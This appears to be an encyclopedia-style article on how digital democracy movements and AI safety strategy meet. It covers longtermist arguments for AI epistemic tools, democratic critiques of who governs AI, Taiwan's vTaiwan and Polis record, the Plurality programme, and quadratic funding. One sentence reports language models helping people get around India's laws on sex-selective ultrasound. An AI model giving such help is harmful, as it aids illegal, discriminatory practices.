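# Digital democracy movements and AI safety strategy

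## Why AI safety strategists and digital democrats came to share a subject

Digital democracy is the use of software to help large numbers of people take part in public decisions. AI safety is the effort to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in that field plan for the worst outcomes, in which advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. Since about 2022, people in the two fields have borrowed ideas from each other and sometimes worked together. Both groups are interested in how large numbers of people think through hard questions together, and in whether AI can help them do it better.

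### The longtermists

Many AI safety strategists are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Toby Ord set out this view in *The precipice* (2020). He writes that humanity could survive for billions of years, but that since the arrival of nuclear weapons it has faced dangers from which it could never recover, including AI. He calls such a danger an existential risk, one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an irreversible collapse or dystopia also counts.

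Ord's first goal for humanity is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The words "stays low" matter because small risks accumulate. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on the book from the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), reproduces his arithmetic. Suppose the risk falls to 1% per century and remains there. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. Suppose instead that the risk shrinks by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

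(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

because the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10% (0.01 ÷ 0.1). A steady risk would also do if it were small enough: 1 in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

For Ord, existential security requires surviving the next few dangerous decades and also building lasting safeguards, including institutions that manage new risks from their onset and norms that make people more prudent and patient. This leads naturally to the question of how a society makes decisions, which democratic theorists had been working on for much longer.

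### The digital democrats

Digital democrats are a loose group. Civic technologists, often volunteers, write software that helps citizens take part in public decisions; the best-known example is Polis, an opinion-mapping tool that Taiwan's government has used. Deliberative democrats hold that good decisions come from public debate itself and not only from adding up preferences, according to the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers on collective intelligence study when groups solve problems well. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, draws on all three. TIME describes its central question as how ordinary people can have a say in the way transformative technologies develop.

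These people return most often to an institution called the mini-public. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a group that is, as far as possible, a representative subset of the wider population, and that deliberates, reaching its conclusions after receiving information and discussing the issue carefully and openly. While an opinion poll records what people think when asked, a mini-public is supposed to show what they would think after hearing evidence, questioning experts and listening to one another.

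Mini-publics are chosen by sortition, or selection by lottery. In the two-stage version that the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* describes (the OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies), a public authority first invites a very large number of randomly chosen people. A second draw then picks the final group from those who volunteer. This draw can correct for age, region or education, but it still draws only from people who wanted to come, which it cannot fully correct for. Farrell and colleagues nonetheless regard random selection as the feature that separates mini-publics from other participatory processes, since elections, interest groups and open invitations all bring in a different sort of person with a different frame of mind.

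Members sit at tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator, hear from experts whom the organisers have vetted, and then write recommendations with reasons. The largest common form is the citizens' assembly, in which about 100 people meet over about 20 days, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal to use the method for data governance. Some scholars want the recommendations to stay advisory, others think they should bind the government if enough members agree, and a third group would fill a chamber of parliament by lot. If the recommendations are only advisory, the sponsor can take up the ones it likes and drop the rest.

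The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 deliberative processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens. Of the 148 that took place from 2021 to 2023, 60 dealt with the environment, where policies impose burdens now and bring benefits decades later. Governing advanced AI involves a similar delay, though the technology changes much faster than the climate does.

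### The case for epistemic tools

Longtermists use "epistemics" to mean the ways people form beliefs. AI for epistemics covers proposals for AI tools that help people and institutions reach true and well-considered beliefs, and its supporters present it partly as a safety strategy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has developed the argument most fully, basing it on four premises.

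1. Advanced AI will bring decisions with extremely high stakes, some of them irreversible.
2. People and institutions now reason about such matters badly, and worse than they need to.
3. AI tools can improve that reasoning.
4. The improvement can come early enough to affect the decisions.

If all four hold, then people who want to reduce existential risk should help build such tools now. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be working to speed up useful AI applications, a category that also includes tools for coordination and automated safety research.

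Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that better beliefs would greatly reduce the danger because an AI takeover or human extinction would probably be an unforced error. Hardly anyone in power wants either outcome, so if one happened, the most likely cause would be that somebody underestimated the risk. The essay estimates, in what is offered as a personal view, that the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. That estimate depends on underestimating the risk being the main problem. The head of an AI company might see the danger clearly and carry on because a rival would otherwise get there first. Better forecasts wouldn't help much in that case, which is why Forethought pairs epistemic tools with tools for negotiating and for checking that others keep their promises.

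The claim that people reason worse than they need to rests on less evidence, and the same essay presents it as plausible rather than proven. It argues that people's beliefs are distorted by political and self-serving incentives as well as by lack of information, and that those incentives will not disappear when AI makes research easy. Bad habits of belief may even entrench themselves, because people who reason poorly are also poor at telling which sources or methods would correct them.

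Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) gives more concrete reasons for thinking that AI can help. One is that when skilled investigation becomes cheap, people can gather overwhelming evidence on questions that were too expensive to settle before. Another is that researchers can control exactly what an AI system has seen. They can train a model only on material from before a certain date, have it forecast events that have since taken place, and measure which methods of reasoning got closest. They cannot do this cleanly with human experts, who already know what happened. A system with a good record on these forecasts might then earn some trust on questions that are still open.

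The same document contains the best objections. AI may become better than any human at persuasion, so that what people believe depends more on who controls the systems than on what is true. People may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they dislike and so lose the chance to change their minds. And if AI systems make the decisions, leaders will no longer need accurate beliefs to stay in power. The third premise is therefore conditional. AI can improve collective reasoning if people build and use it for that purpose, but the default may be worse.

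The argument is most distinctive on timing. It draws on differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom gave an early version in his book *Superintelligence*. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) takes low-emission energy as its model, because climate policy has already tried to bring forward technologies that reduce a risk. Applied to AI, the idea is that the order of inventions matters more than the overall pace. An AI system that can give sound strategic advice is much more useful if it arrives six months before the systems it is supposed to advise on than six months after. Forethought concedes that outsiders might speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, since companies will build those anyway, but thinks they could bring forward tools with a weak market by many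 months or even years.

Forethought separates AI abilities into "understanding" (forecasting, policy analysis, philosophy) and "building" (coding, biological research, AI research itself). Building tends to give quick, clear feedback, such as whether code runs. Understanding involves messy evidence from many fields, and political bias gets in the way. These differences suggest that understanding needs its own methods and so could advance separately from building, although there are exceptions on every point. There is also a worry that any useful AI product adds to the general rush to develop AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats this as a real concern for tools that automate research and a small one for tools such as negotiation software.

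### The democratic complaint

The democratic case starts with who decides. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* argues that choices that affect everyone, such as when to release a model, how much risk is acceptable and which principles should govern a model's behaviour, are left by default to a small percentage of the people they will affect. It proposes wider participation, through processes that inform these decisions and hold the people who make them accountable.

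Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, makes the complaint more sharply in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She cites "We Must Act Now", a statement which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards the benefit of society, and Landemore points out that society appears there only as a beneficiary. She sees the same problem in "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of a race to superintelligence, which in her view treats the public as a population for elites to protect. She also cites the new "constitution" that Anthropic published in January for its Claude model. Tens of millions of people talk to Claude, but a small internal team wrote the document with advice from a handful of outside experts and the model itself.

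It is hard to dispute that few people decide how AI is developed and used. The case for wider participation needs more argument, because a company can consult a million people and change nothing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper that applies the theory of voting and collective choice to AI, aims to reduce unilateral decisions about the technology, which collecting feedback does not do by itself. Landemore grants that a fast consultation run through chatbots would have limited legitimacy because it would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She replies that early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women in the room, began from an exclusion at least as serious, and that later generations corrected it.

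The democratic case is partly about knowledge as well as fairness. In *AI + Democracy*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Siddarth (2025) described language models that got around India's laws on sex-selective ultrasound. A safety team on another continent is unlikely to think of testing for that. On this view, people affected by AI know things that a central authority doesn't, so decisions made without them are worse.

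### Whether to slow down

Despite their different starting points, the two groups ask engineers for similar things. The tools in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) include "fast facilitation", software that helps a group find its main points of agreement and disagreement and settle on something everyone can live with. They also include tests of whether AI models avoid bias and manipulation. The Collective Intelligence Project already runs AI-assisted deliberations in more than 70 countries. Its *Democracy and AI* announced its own tests of whether models are truthful and impartial, but public deliberation would help to set the criteria.

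Forethought treats the question of whether to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as a coordination problem. Several companies and governments might all prefer a pace slow enough to be confident that the systems are safe, yet each keeps going because it cannot count on the others to stop. Facilitation software could show them that they share this preference, and negotiation and verification tools could help them turn it into a deal. The measure of success is whether the chance of catastrophe goes down.

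A democrat might commission the same facilitation software. A few executives and officials currently set the speed of AI development, which will affect people's jobs, their children's schooling and perhaps their survival. The software would let a large and varied public work out what it wants and put that to the people in charge. The democrat would call this a success if those affected had a real say under fair conditions and the result influenced the decision.

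These reasons affect the design. A private meeting of a dozen company heads and ministers might be enough for the longtermist purpose, but it is the problem that the democratic purpose is meant to solve, even if they choose the right speed. The two purposes do overlap. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques seize and keep power at everyone else's expense, and Farrell and colleagues say that one purpose of mini-publics is to reach the "best possible answer" to a problem.

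The two groups' reasons for supporting public deliberation differ most clearly when the answer is unwelcome. Suppose a representative assembly heard the evidence on catastrophic risk, questioned the experts for several weekends and then recommended faster AI development. A deliberative democrat would have good grounds to accept the recommendation, while a longtermist who still thought the risk was high would start looking for what had gone wrong with the assembly.

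## Taiwan's experiments with Polis and vTaiwan

Digital democrats often cite Taiwan as evidence that their methods work on national policy. Divya Siddarth wrote a favourable account of its system, *Taiwan: Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works*, before she co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project. Other observers, several of them in Taiwan, think the country's results fall short of its reputation.

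### From the Sunflower Movement to vTaiwan

In 2014 hundreds of Sunflower Movement protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament to oppose a trade bill with mainland China, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. Audrey Tang, a programmer who worked with the protesters, later became Taiwan's first digital minister. In a 2025 interview on archive.tw, a public archive of Tang's conversations, Tang said President Ma Ying-jeou's approval rating was 9% at the time, so any project with more public support than that met little resistance. Tang also said many of the people who led discussions during the occupation had learned how to do it in government youth programmes a decade earlier.

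The software came from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic technology volunteers. Its motto, "Fork the government", uses the programmers' term for copying a piece of software and developing it in a new direction. After the occupation, the premier asked each cabinet minister to find a "reverse mentor", a younger adviser from civic technology. Jaclyn Tsai, the minister responsible for adapting the law to new technology, invited Tang and another g0v member, and went to g0v's hackathons.

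The result was vTaiwan (the "v" stands for "virtual"), a consultation process that volunteers ran outside the government in close contact with civil servants. The main study of it is *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin and other insiders, including Tang. The paper describes the process's aim as "rough consensus" on national issues, meaning a position most people can live with.

vTaiwan dealt with the law on digital technology, but people also wanted to raise other matters. The government therefore opened Join, a petition site, in 2015. If a petition gathers 5,000 signatures, the responsible ministry has to reply. The first citizens' initiative on Join sped up public insurance coverage for an expensive cancer drug. Tang entered the cabinet in 2016 and set up a network of participation officers, civil servants in each ministry whose job is to bring the public into its work. For three years before the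 pandemic they worked through two cases a month, one that they chose from the petitions and one that ministers put forward.

### How Polis finds agreement

vTaiwan's best-known tool is Polis. Participants read short statements that other participants have written, and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but cannot reply to anyone, so arguments have nowhere to grow. vTaiwan's original instructions for the Uber consultation, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked people to begin with "I feel", to write each feeling as a separate statement and to avoid questions. They also explained that the purpose was to find different groups and the views they shared, and that nobody was counting heads.

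Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.

The Uber consultation had 197 statements, so each person's votes marked a point in a space of 197 dimensions, too many to visualise. Polis uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the directions along which people differ most. It uses the top two as the axes of a flat map, on which people who vote alike land near each other. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. It places a number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

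Polis then looks for statements that all the groups support. For each group it calculates a smoothed agreement rate:

(1 + agrees) ÷ (2 + votes)

The added numbers keep small samples from producing extreme rates. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the raw rate is 100% but the smoothed rate is 2/3. The group-informed consensus score is the product of the smoothed rates across all groups.

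| | Group 1 (80 votes) | Group 2 (18 votes) | Total agreeing | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 agree: 79/82 ≈ 0.96 | 4 agree: 5/20 = 0.25 | 82 of 98 | 0.24 |
| B | 60 agree: 61/82 ≈ 0.74 | 14 agree: 15/20 = 0.75 | 74 of 98 | 0.56 |

A would win a majority vote, but Polis scores B much higher. Because Polis multiplies across groups, low agreement in one group lowers the score even when the others strongly agree, and a group of 18 has as much influence as a group of 80. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related idea.

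Statement A would still appear in the results as typical of group 1. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes Polis's measure of how representative a statement is, which is the probability that people inside a group vote a certain way divided by the probability that people outside it do. Members of group 1 are nearly four times as likely as others to agree with A (0.96 ÷ 0.25). The ratio for B is about 1, so B barely distinguishes the groups.

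These scores depend heavily on how the software groups people. If it had put all 98 people into one group, A would have scored 83/100 and B 75/100, and A would have won. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with a smoothed rate of 0.8 in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

There are technical doubts about the groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether this kind of clustering is a sound way to help people deliberate. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the daily data from the Uber consultation, adds that it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from that of the platform's design, the users and the issue. Participants who see two camps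 on the map may reasonably conclude that the public has two camps, even though the method produces part of the pattern.

### The Uber case

Uber had started UberX in Taiwan, a service in which drivers without a taxi licence carried passengers in private cars. Taxi companies objected, and the law did not clearly cover the service. vTaiwan took up the issue in the summer of 2015. *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, calls this the first test of the process. Tsai described it at the time as version 2.0, since she had already held consultations with other tools.

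Tang says the volunteers kept to three topics: how UberX drivers should pay tax, buy insurance and register. Tang divided the process into four stages: establishing facts, gathering feelings, interpreting both in a meeting, and having the cabinet decide.

In the first stage, organisers surveyed stakeholders and published reference material that anyone could add to. The second stage was the Polis conversation, which ran for four weeks and drew about 3,000 participants, according to Shareable, a magazine about the sharing economy. Tang's 2016 account, excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, describes how four opinion groups merged into two within days. One, with 45% of participants, formed around a call for Taipei's city government to cancel Uber's company registration. The other liked the service. Participants kept adding statements in search of wider support,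 and one statement eventually reached 95% agreement across the groups.

Each side could find something useful in the results. Uber published its own analysis, which concluded that most participants viewed the sharing economy very positively and wanted suitable new rules. It also found that experience with Uber shaped opinion, with 81% of users agreeing with one statement about safety, compared with 34% of non-users.

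The third stage was a face-to-face meeting on 27 August 2015, which the organisers streamed online. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the participants were Tsai, officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, academics, a taxi company, the head of a taxi trade association, and two managers and a lawyer from Uber. Tang presented six joint recommendations from Polis. One was that regulation should be fair and not protect vested interests, and another was that Uber should pay tax in a way that convinced the public. Tang warned that some of the recommendations contradicted each other.

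The ministry of transport then had 15 minutes to reply. Its official argued that UberX had little to do with sharing, because the driver goes where the passenger wants and Uber sets the price, trains the drivers and assigns the trips. In the official's view, UberX was a taxi business entering a market that already had too many taxis, whose drivers earned on average a little over NT$20,000 a month. Uber also got 15 minutes and replied that both opinion groups wanted new regulations. The statements that won support in Polis could not settle whether Uber drivers were taxi drivers, since people who agree that rules should be fair may still disagree about that.

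Nine months later, on 23 May 2016, the cabinet agreed to ratify the points of consensus, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. From that July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and "high-end" taxis that passengers book by app could operate if they did not undercut existing services on price. The article also reports that fines for Uber drivers were rising and that the poll and meeting do not appear to have "solved" the problem.

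The conflict went on for years. According to a 2019 opinion piece in the Taipei Times, the legislature passed the world's harshest penalty for carrying passengers illegally. Uber later returned in partnership with rental car companies, then faced new restrictions known as the "Uber clause". In *Service Continues*, Uber complains that the ministry left the company, its drivers and its customers out of the consultation on those rules. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but a lasting settlement would have prevented a second fight over the same service, and the ministry seems not to have felt bound to repeat the process that produced the first settlement.

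### The argument over the record

Supporters usually cite the number of cases. Tang told the American scholar Beth Noveck's team in a conversation (archive.tw, 2020) that there were still 26 pieces of legislation. New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, an extract from Tang's book with the economist Glen Weyl, gives 28 issues, of which 80% led to legislative action, and about 200,000 users at the peak.

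"Legislative action" is a generous measure. In the 2020 conversation, Tang said that a few cases had moved from draft to law without changing the total, so the 26 must have included drafts. By then, a case on electric scooters had produced an agreement among the interested parties but no regulation. The counts also don't account for what parliament would have done without vTaiwan, which may have had a large effect on some of these laws and almost none on others.

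The strongest evidence for Polis comes from deadlocked disputes. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* describes a dispute about online alcohol sales in which each side turned out to be willing to give the other most of what it wanted. Polis is well suited to disputes like this one, where people overestimate how far apart they are.

The government has never had to act on vTaiwan's results. The activist Wu Min Hsuan told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the process "needs real power". Nick Aspinwall's Daily Beast article, "Taiwan Tried to Digitize Democracy. It Was a Huge Flop", made the harshest version of this complaint. In it, Jason Hsu, a former legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, said that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators did not take it seriously because they could ignore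 it. Noveck had praised the project in 2018 as "far more institutionalized" than similar efforts elsewhere, but in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* she wrote that the article confirmed what she had "long suspected and feared".

Even a draft of Tang and Weyl's book conceded some of this. In March 2024 a volunteer pasted a passage from it into the chat channel of g0v (2024) and asked whether the group should help correct it. The passage attributed "a relative decline" to the intensive effort vTaiwan needed, its narrow scope and the government's freedom not to respond. The pandemic made things worse because, as Tang acknowledges, most volunteers moved to pandemic work in 2020.

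Tang replies to the critics that vTaiwan was a prototype, and that the government made parts of it permanent in Join and the participation officers. This is largely fair, since Join has a legal footing and staff in every ministry, and reaches far more people. But a petition site collects support for one proposal, whereas Polis is used to find proposals that opposing groups can both support. The participation officers' meetings kept some of the deliberation, but Tang describes the process as now "essentially a Join-only kickoff". The government kept the part of vTaiwan that lets citizens put items on the agenda, while the method for finding agreement mostly stayed with the volunteers.

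Tang also argues that the method suits only some problems. If a matter is neither urgent nor unclear, officials can deal with it and public engagement adds little. This explains why there were so few cases, but not why legislators could disregard their results.

Noveck compares vTaiwan with Madrid, where residents had submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform since 2015 and one had become policy. By that standard vTaiwan did well. *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"* (Robbins, 2022) objects to the label, which foreign articles apply to the country because of a few familiar stories, such as the Uber legislation and pandemic technology.

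### The 2024 assembly and the law on scam advertising

In the most recent well-known case, Taiwan held a citizens' assembly in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which use AI-generated videos of celebrities, and parliament passed a related law within months. The link between the two is weaker than in the usual account, in which parliament turned the assembly's recommendations into law.

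The ministry of digital affairs, which Tang then led, held the assembly online on 23 March 2024 with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The ministry and the Stanford lab both say its official subject was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". Scam advertising was one concern in a wider discussion of false information and deepfakes.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. From the respondents, they chose people to match the population by age, sex and region, and they separately recruited some professionals from the digital industry. The 447 people who attended were split into 44 groups of about ten.

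The match did not extend to education or work. About 88% of the people who spent the Saturday afternoon discussing AI policy had a college or graduate degree. The organisers had wanted roughly half of the participants to need a computer or the internet for their jobs, but 93% did.

Stanford's software ran the small groups in place of human facilitators. It queued speakers, limited their time, encouraged quieter members to speak and transcribed the discussion live. Participants had read a briefing, reviewed by seven experts, with arguments on each side. Each group then sent its most important questions to a panel of eight specialists. Because this was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, its "recommendations" are levels of support for proposals that the organisers wrote.

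About 85% of participants wanted substantial fines for large platforms that damaged information integrity by misusing AI, 84% wanted the power to suspend AI systems that broke the standards until they passed a review, and 90% wanted users to label AI-generated material. While 85% said the platforms should bear the main responsibility, 86% said the government should. Most of these majorities existed before the discussion, which slightly reduced them. Support for fines, for example, had been about 90%. The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms, which fell by 27.5 points to 56%. The discussion did not create a consensus for regulation, but it seems to have made people more cautious.

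The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to the Ministry of Justice. The legislature passed it on 12 July, as Taiwan Today reports, and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July. On 16 September the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) published the criteria for deciding which advertising platforms the act covers. The government designated four foreign operators that month, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

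The law prohibits large advertising platforms from distributing fraudulent content. Platforms that learn an advertisement is a scam must remove it and identify to the police whoever bought and paid for it, according to the Taipei Times' *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. The ministry's report on the assembly also describes a duty to disclose deepfakes of people in advertisements.

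These duties fit what the assembly favoured, and the ministry presents the bill as a response to public expectations. But the government had been working on fraud since July 2022, when it issued its first strategy guidelines, and had already amended five other laws, so the bill would very probably have existed without the assembly. The ministry says the public's feedback "aligns with" the draft, which is a more modest claim than the popular story. The assembly may well have helped by showing legislators and platform companies that strict rules had broad support, and the ministry discussed the public's concerns with international technology companies on 17 April.

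The government has since enforced the Act, fining Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, NT$1 million on 22 May 2025 and NT$15 million on 30 June (about half a million US dollars in total), according to the Taipei Times (2025). Advertisers on the largest platforms must now use their real names. On 30 December 2025 the legislature raised the penalties for fraud and lowered the threshold for a high-value case from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, the Taipei Times reports.

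### vTaiwan in 2025 and 2026

vTaiwan's volunteers still meet weekly and have turned much of their attention to AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes their consultation on AI regulation in December 2024. By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Polis, and 44 people who had invited themselves came to a workshop in Taipei three days later. Polis divided the online voters into five opinion groups, or about 20 people each on average. That is enough to bring out ideas for a discussion, but far too few to show what Taiwanese people think about AI.

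Politics in Taiwan has also become more polarised. Volunteers used Polis in 2024, early in the Bluebird movement, a series of protests over the powers of parliament. In the 2025 interview, Tang said this bridge-building effort had faded by the following summer, when radicals dominated the campaign to recall legislators and the recall failed. Meanwhile, Join has grown. Petitions on issues such as child protection and a fee for inspecting Bluetooth devices have attracted up to hundreds of thousands of signatures, where a few thousand once seemed a lot.

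Polis has spread well beyond Taiwan. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic used it to collect public input for an AI model's constitution, and Austria's citizens' climate council used it alongside its meetings. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, notes that Dutch ministries and provinces have been developing their own version since 2023 and are running several pilots.

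## Plurality as a political programme for technology

Audrey Tang and the economist Glen Weyl turned Taiwan's experience into a general programme for technology. They set it out in *Plurality* (2024), a book they wrote with dozens of volunteers and released into the public domain. They define plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference" and often write it as ⿻, a character made of two overlapping squares.

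### What plurality claims

The book's chapter *What is ⿻?* combines a description of society, a value judgement and a task for engineers. In the description, which comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, society is made up of overlapping groups rather than separate individuals or a single mass, and people get their identities from the particular mix of groups they belong to. A city dweller might work with one group, worship with another and support a football team with a third.

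The value judgement, which Weyl and Tang credit to the political theorist Danielle Allen, is that diversity drives progress but can also explode into conflict, and that societies succeed largely to the extent that they put diversity to use. The engineers' task is to build the tools for this, much as earlier engineers built engines to get useful work from burning fuel. Tang's former job title contained the Mandarin word *shuwei*, which means both "digital" and "plural".

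Weyl and Tang define their programme against two rivals, technocracy and libertarianism. Technocrats want AI and a small elite to run the economy and make sure everyone gets a share of the proceeds. Libertarians want strong property rights and free contracts, and rely on people's freedom to leave any system that treats them badly. Weyl and Tang think both sides see only individuals and one social whole, argue about how much authority each should have, and overlook the groups in between. They call this mistake "monist atomism". Weyl expects technocracy to end in authoritarian rule, libertarianism to end in conflict, and democracy in its present form to stagnate.

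Plurality also goes further than ordinary pluralism, which values the existence of many different groups. Weyl's essay *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022) already included cooperation between groups in its definition of pluralism. A more relaxed pluralist might be satisfied if groups left one another alone.

Scam detection illustrates the difference. Google announced an Android feature that analyses phone calls on the device and warns users of likely fraud. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, saw it as a step towards more oppressive scanning. Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that lets people turn each filter on or off. Someone who distrusts one filter can turn it off and keep the others, whereas the libertarian remedy would be to buy a different phone.

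### The argument against a single superintelligence

Some AI developers aim to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person or institution. Weyl and Tang think a single system that plans for everyone is the wrong goal. Weyl had already defended this view in "How AI Fails Us", an essay he co-wrote.

*Plurality* starts from the claim that no single model can describe a complex system well enough to run it. It cites Gödel's theorem, which sets limits on what mathematics can prove, and chaotic systems, in which a tiny change at the start leads to a very different result later. These examples rule out perfect prediction, but a planner may not need it. Physicists have no simple formula for predicting the long-run motion of three bodies under gravity, yet they can describe trillions of molecules using temperature and pressure. A single AI system could also keep many models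 and switch between them, as scientists do.

Weyl and Tang also argue, in the chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, that nobody can write down the right goal in advance, because people revise their idea of a good society as they deal with others unlike themselves. They think a fixed formula, such as the "social welfare function" that economists often use to judge policies by how well off everyone is, would lock in early mistakes. This is the strongest part of the argument, and many AI safety researchers share the fear that a powerful system will pursue a badly chosen goal. Some of those researchers hope to give the system better goals, while Weyl and Tang would rather that no system could impose its goals on everyone.

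They conclude from these premises that a unified planner would at best hide social differences and at worst erase them. To show that this would also make society less capable, they need the further premise that cooperation across difference achieves more than concentration does.

### Does cooperation achieve more than concentration?

Weyl and Tang offer a theoretical reason and a historical one. The theory is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that trading partners gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 legal summaries or 20 care plans in an hour, and a nurse can write one summary or two care plans. If the nurse spends the hour on care plans, the system can write two fewer care plans and ten more summaries. Together they produce the same number of care plans and nine more summaries than if the nurse had written a summary.

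The gain exists only because the system's time is limited. If its owner can run a second copy for less than the nurse's wage, the owner has no reason to hire the nurse. Ricardo compared trade with isolation, so his result doesn't show whether many cooperating groups would outperform one dominant system.

The historical evidence comes from the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, who used a population's migratory distance from Africa as a stand-in for its diversity. Weyl and Tang conclude from this work that growth depends on how well a society uses its differences. But Ashraf and Galor's 2013 paper found a hump-shaped relationship, in which both very low and very high diversity held development back. They also compared whole societies over very long periods, so their results are a weak guide to competition between AI projects.

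The book's own economics raise a further difficulty. Weyl and Tang want cooperation to be "supermodular", meaning that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. They explain in the chapter *Social Markets* that markets fund this kind of production poorly, and that owners who can charge for access often become monopolists. The property that makes cooperation valuable can therefore reward whoever gathers the most resources in one place. They also admit that cooperation can reduce the diversity it depends on, as when global trade gives everyone more kinds of food but makes their cultures more alike.

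The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that groups who differ can gain a great deal by working together, but it does not show that they would outperform a concentrated AI project. A better argument against a single superintelligence is the danger of letting one system or company choose goals for everyone. Weyl's group at Microsoft seems to have shifted its emphasis. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* assumes that large general-purpose AI models are reshaping the world, and calls for research into how democratic societies can adapt, on the same scale as the effort to build the models.

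### Quadratic funding

Plurality's most exact mechanism is quadratic funding, a way of sharing out a matching fund among projects that benefit many people. Such projects usually get too little money because each donor considers only their own benefit. In *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl propose that a project should receive

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. The matching fund pays the difference between F and what the donors gave. Suppose three projects each raise $100:

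| Project | Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Paid by the matching fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sculpture | 1 gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| Workshop | 4 gifts of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| Playground | 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The sculpture's only donor would have to give $10,000 for the sculpture to receive as much as the playground, which has a hundred donors. If the matching fund holds only $1,020, a tenth of the $10,200 it owes, it can pay a tenth of each subsidy, which is $30 for the workshop and $990 for the playground.

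The formula is designed to cancel out the free-rider problem. Let vᵢ be the value to person i of one more dollar spent on the playground. Spending is at the right level when these values, added up over everyone, come to $1. Without matching, people stop giving once their own vᵢ falls to $1, which is much too early. Under the formula, a small increase in person i's gift cᵢ raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ times as much, where S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. A selfish donor therefore gives until vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. Added up over all donors, these values come to S/S = 1, so spending is at the right level.

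The proof assumes that people decide independently, and collusion breaks the mechanism. A person who gives $1 million to their own project gets $1 million back. If two people each give $1 million to a project they secretly share, it receives (1,000 + 1,000)² = $4 million, doubling their money. Without a cap, they could do this with any sum. One person can also pose as many people. If the sculpture's donor splits the $100 among 100 fake accounts, the sculpture gets $10,000.

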